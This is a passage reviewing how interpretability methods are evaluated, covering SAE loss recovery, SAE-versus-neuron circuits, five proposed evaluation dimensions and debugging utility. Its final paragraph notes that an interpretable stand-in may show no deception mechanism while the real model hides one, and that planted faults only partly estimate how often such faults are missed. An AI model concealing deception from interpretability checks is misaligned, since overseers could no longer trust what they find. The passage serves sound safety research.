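A standard measure of reconstruction puts the SAE's output back into the model and checks how well the model still predicts text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, give the formula

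$$\text{loss recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's prediction error with the reconstructed activations, with the activations removed, or with the original activations. If these errors are 3.5, 8 and 3, loss recovery is (8 − 3.5)/(8 − 3), or 0.9.

A circuit can also score 0.9, but its score measures faithfulness on one task after changes almost everywhere in the model, while the SAE's measures how well the model predicts text in general after a change at one point. Their sizes aren't comparable either, because an SAE's size is a number of active features and a circuit's is a share of the model's connections. Ranking SAEs and circuits together would require converting between these quantities, and there is no obvious way to do that.

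Researchers can compare SAE features with neurons by building circuits out of each. Arora, Wu and colleagues did this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) for subject–verb agreement, where Llama-3.1 has to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". Many earlier studies had treated the outputs of the model's MLP blocks, which process each word position separately, as its neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside those blocks instead, and got circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better way of estimating each neuron's importance, they needed only about 200 neurons for nearly perfect scores, which made the neuron circuits as small as those built from SAE features.

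The test used only 40 held-out sentence pairs for each of four sentence types, but it shows that a comparison between SAEs and neurons depends on which numbers count as neurons. In MIB, any single number in a model's internal vectors counts as a neuron, so its neuron results and those of Arora and colleagues concern partly different things.

Barez and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks widely accepted standards for benchmarks. They propose evaluating every method on five dimensions:

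- Attribution faithfulness: whether the importance scores match the effects of changing the parts.
- Completeness: how much of the behaviour the explanation covers.
- Stability: whether the result survives a new random seed or a rewording of the prompt.
- Causal validity: whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
- Human interpretability: whether people can understand and use the explanation.

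The five dimensions broaden the three properties that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2019. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting all five, but they use different formulas for different kinds of explanation, so two methods' stability scores may not be comparable. They also leave open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth.

### Judging an explanation by the faults it finds

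Another approach is to judge an explanation by what people can do with it, whatever its form. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests three practical uses: fixing known faults, detecting faulty reasoning behind correct answers, and predicting failures before they happen. Tests of these uses could compare SAEs, circuits and heatmaps.

Barez and colleagues propose a measure called debugging utility, which is the share of errors people fix with an explanation minus the share they fix without it.

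Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf-and-husky experiment comes close to this, although it tested whether people could find a fault, not whether they could fix it. After students saw the explanations, the share who suspected that the model was relying on snow rose by 48 percentage points, to 93%. But the same students took both parts of the test, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the photographs a second time.

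The experiment also compared giving people explanations only with giving them none, though a simpler tool might have worked just as well. A second group could have seen the misclassified photographs side by side, with snow in every picture labelled "wolf". Barez and colleagues complain that many proposed methods lack comparisons with simple alternatives such as behavioural tests, random activations or individual neurons.

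Repairs need similar controls. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) studied retraining only the parts of a language model that a circuit method had located, in selections of 500 to 4,000 parts. Small selections left out parts that would become important during retraining, while large ones were so similar to retraining the whole model that success was little evidence the method had located the right parts. Retraining the same number of random parts would show how much the method's choice of parts contributed.

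A successful repair doesn't show that the explanation was correct. Lee, Liu and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the Spanish masculine "el" might respond to doctors or to men, and those data can't be used to tell which. Switching the neuron off would remove "el" in either case. If the neuron responds to men, switching it off would also damage correct translations of sentences about men, but a test containing only doctors wouldn't reveal the damage.

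Practical tests are least helpful when a method finds nothing wrong. Barez and colleagues give the example of researchers who use an interpretable stand-in for a model, such as an SAE, and find no mechanism for deception. The original model may still have one that the stand-in did not reproduce. Researchers can estimate how often a method misses faults by planting some, but the estimate applies to real faults only if they resemble the planted ones.
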